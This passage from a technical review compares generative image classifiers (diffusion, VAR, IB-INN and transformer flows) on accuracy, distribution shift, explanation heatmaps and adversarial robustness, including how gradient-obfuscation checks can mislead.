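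| VAR, plain | 83.3 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| VAR, improved | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

The IB-INN's 51.1% is hard to reconcile with the 67.3% that Mackowiak and colleagues reported for the same setting on all thousand classes. Choosing among fewer classes should be easier, and ResNet-50's accuracy did rise, from 77.4% to 91.9%. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged over ten crops of each image, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The images may have been prepared differently, or the flow may still have been choosing among all thousand classes. The comparison also uses the least accurate of the trained flows. Those trained with higher values of β reached up to 76% on all thousand classes. The diffusion model's real lead over flows is therefore probably much smaller than 39 points.

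On ImageNet-A, the diffusion and VAR classifiers beat every ResNet, while the IB-INN has no advantage over the ResNets. But the dataset was built from images that a ResNet misclassified, which puts ResNets at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 scores even lower than the smaller ResNet-18, which gets 3.6%. The vision transformer beats all the generative models.

The diffusion model's other good result is 53.7% on sketches. Chen, Inouye and Gao suggest this comes from training on noise, because neither VAR nor the IB-INN does well on sketches. But each shifted set has only about a thousand images, so the diffusion model's lead of 1.7 points over ViT-B/16 could be chance. Discriminative models are ahead on the remaining three sets. MeanFlow, a diffusion-type model designed to generate images in one step, reached only 50.3%, against 86.3% for the standard diffusion model with the same number of draws,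 so its speed-up for generation didn't carry over to classification.

Part of the improvement in VAR came from a fine-tuning loss called condition contrastive alignment. The loss raises an image's likelihood under the correct label and lowers it under a wrong one, both relative to the pretrained model. This resembles the way the IB-INN pushes wrong class means away from an image. Fine-tuning with this loss raised VAR's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.7% and improved the Fréchet Inception Distance of its generated images from 12.0 to 4.0, whereas putting more weight on classification in the IB-INN made generated images worse. But good-looking images don't imply accurate densities, so the result doesn't show that VAR avoids the trade-off between classification and density.

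Larger VAR models generated better images but classified worse. Across four sizes, from smallest to largest, plain accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.8%, 75.7% and 65.0%. Chen, Inouye and Gao explain that a strong model can predict the fine token maps from the coarse ones even under the wrong label, so the label makes less difference. By contrast, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the accuracy of diffusion models on CelebA rose as the validation loss fell, and it was already about 90% while the generated faces still had obvious flaws. So neither image quality nor model size reliably predicts how well a generative model will classify.

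VAR's token probabilities can also produce a heatmap, which shows how much the label changes each token's log-probability. Computing it takes two passes, one with the label and one without. Chen, Inouye and Gao tested the heatmaps by adding or removing the highest-scoring tokens first and tracking the probability of the correct class. After fine-tuning, VAR's heatmaps did slightly better than those from LIME and SHAP, two standard explanation methods. But the test only adds or drops terms that the model has already computed from the complete image. Hiding the corresponding part of the image and running the model again would be a stronger test.

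### Are diffusion classifiers hard to attack?

The exact-gradient attack on the 2021 score-based classifier left it with no correct predictions, but later work on diffusion reports much better results. The method in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) first adjusts the image to lower its denoising error without using any label, which should move an altered image back towards natural ones. A diffusion classifier then picks the label.

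This defence is difficult to evaluate because the adjustment is itself an optimisation, which an attacker must differentiate through to get exact gradients, and because the classifier draws random noise. Either could hide useful gradients and make a weak defence look strong. The paper therefore tried one attack with exact gradients and another that replaces the difficult step with a simple approximation, and found nearly the same robustness to both. It also tried to create altered images that already had a low denoising error, so that the adjustment would leave them unchanged, but this attack did no better.

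These are more convincing than the usual checks. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a list of five signs that researchers use to detect hidden gradients. They built a defence based on random noise that passed the test even though its robustness came mainly from hiding its gradients. Their example isn't a diffusion classifier, but it shows that passing the list doesn't rule out hidden gradients. The earlier generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had also passed its own checks before Tramèr and colleagues broke it with an attack aimed at its weakest part.

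A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem, because it covers every attack that changes the input by no more than a given amount. The guarantee is more useful when that amount is larger. Chen, Inouye and Gao cite 2024 work that reports substantial improvements in guaranteed robustness for diffusion classifiers.

According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, all still depend on adversarial training. The paper uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra images and useful features, so the finished classifier needs no extra compute to run. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead trains small classifiers on a fixed diffusion model's features. These classifiers take little compute to train and resist some attacks, but less well than the best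 adversarially trained networks. Neither method compares likelihoods between classes, so their robustness isn't evidence for generative classification.

### Transformer flows

Flows changed too while diffusion models took over image generation. *Image Generation Models* (2026) dates the decline of interest in flows to around 2021 or 2022, soon after the IB-INN papers, and credits TARFlow with reviving it. Its patch-by-patch transformation is:

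zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)) × exp(−α(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

log |det J| = −sum of all entries of α

A transformer computes μ and α from the earlier patches. Every patch except the first changes, whereas a coupling block leaves half its input unchanged. All patches of a given image are known, so computing its density takes one parallel pass. Generating an image is slower because each patch can be computed only after the ones before it.

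TARFlow's 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet also beat the best diffusion-type and autoregressive models that Zhai and colleagues list, which scored 3.20 and 3.43 respectively. A version with only one block, which processes the patches in a single direction, failed completely. The design also needs rescaling, since fixing α at zero worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance from 5.7 to 51.0.

Zhai and colleagues got their record density and their best images from different models. They added the usual uniform noise to the pixels for density, but for image quality they needed Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about six grey levels, which they removed from the generated images afterwards. *The Coupling Within* (2026) also credits this Gaussian noise with greatly improving how well the trained model generalizes. However, it would be a problem for the information-bottleneck loss, because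 Ardizzone and colleagues found that their approximation held only for noise below about a quarter of a grey level.

STARFlow, TARFlow's successor, reaches higher resolutions by modelling the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels, but it no longer gives an exact density for the image. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), which adapts the architecture to molecules, leaves out the autoencoder for this reason. A classifier meant to recognise unfamiliar images from their pixel density would also have to leave it out.

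The only classification results for these flows come from Chen, Xu and colleagues, who raised accuracy by aligning the flow's features with those of a pretrained vision network. Partway through training, aligning the two blocks nearest the image gave 61.6% accuracy, while aligning the two nearest the latent space gave 55.2% but better images. The best linear classifier they trained on an individual layer's features did about as well as their one-step approximation, so the plain TARFlow's low accuracy, about 40%, seems to reflect what the flow has learned and not just the approximation.

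*Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses the information bottleneck to analyse guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the label when a model generates images, rather than to train a classifier. The analysis extends to models that gradually mix an image with independent Gaussian noise. It looks for the point along this path with the best balance between information about the class and information about the image. The paper warns that the objective may break down when the path is deterministic, the problem that led Ardizzone and colleagues to add noise to their images.

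A transformer flow could in principle classify with as little compute as the IB-INN. The TARFlow with the record density-estimation result doesn't take a label as input, so one could replace its single latent Gaussian with one per class and train it with the information-bottleneck loss. The determinant would again cancel between classes, and a single pass would give both the label and the density.
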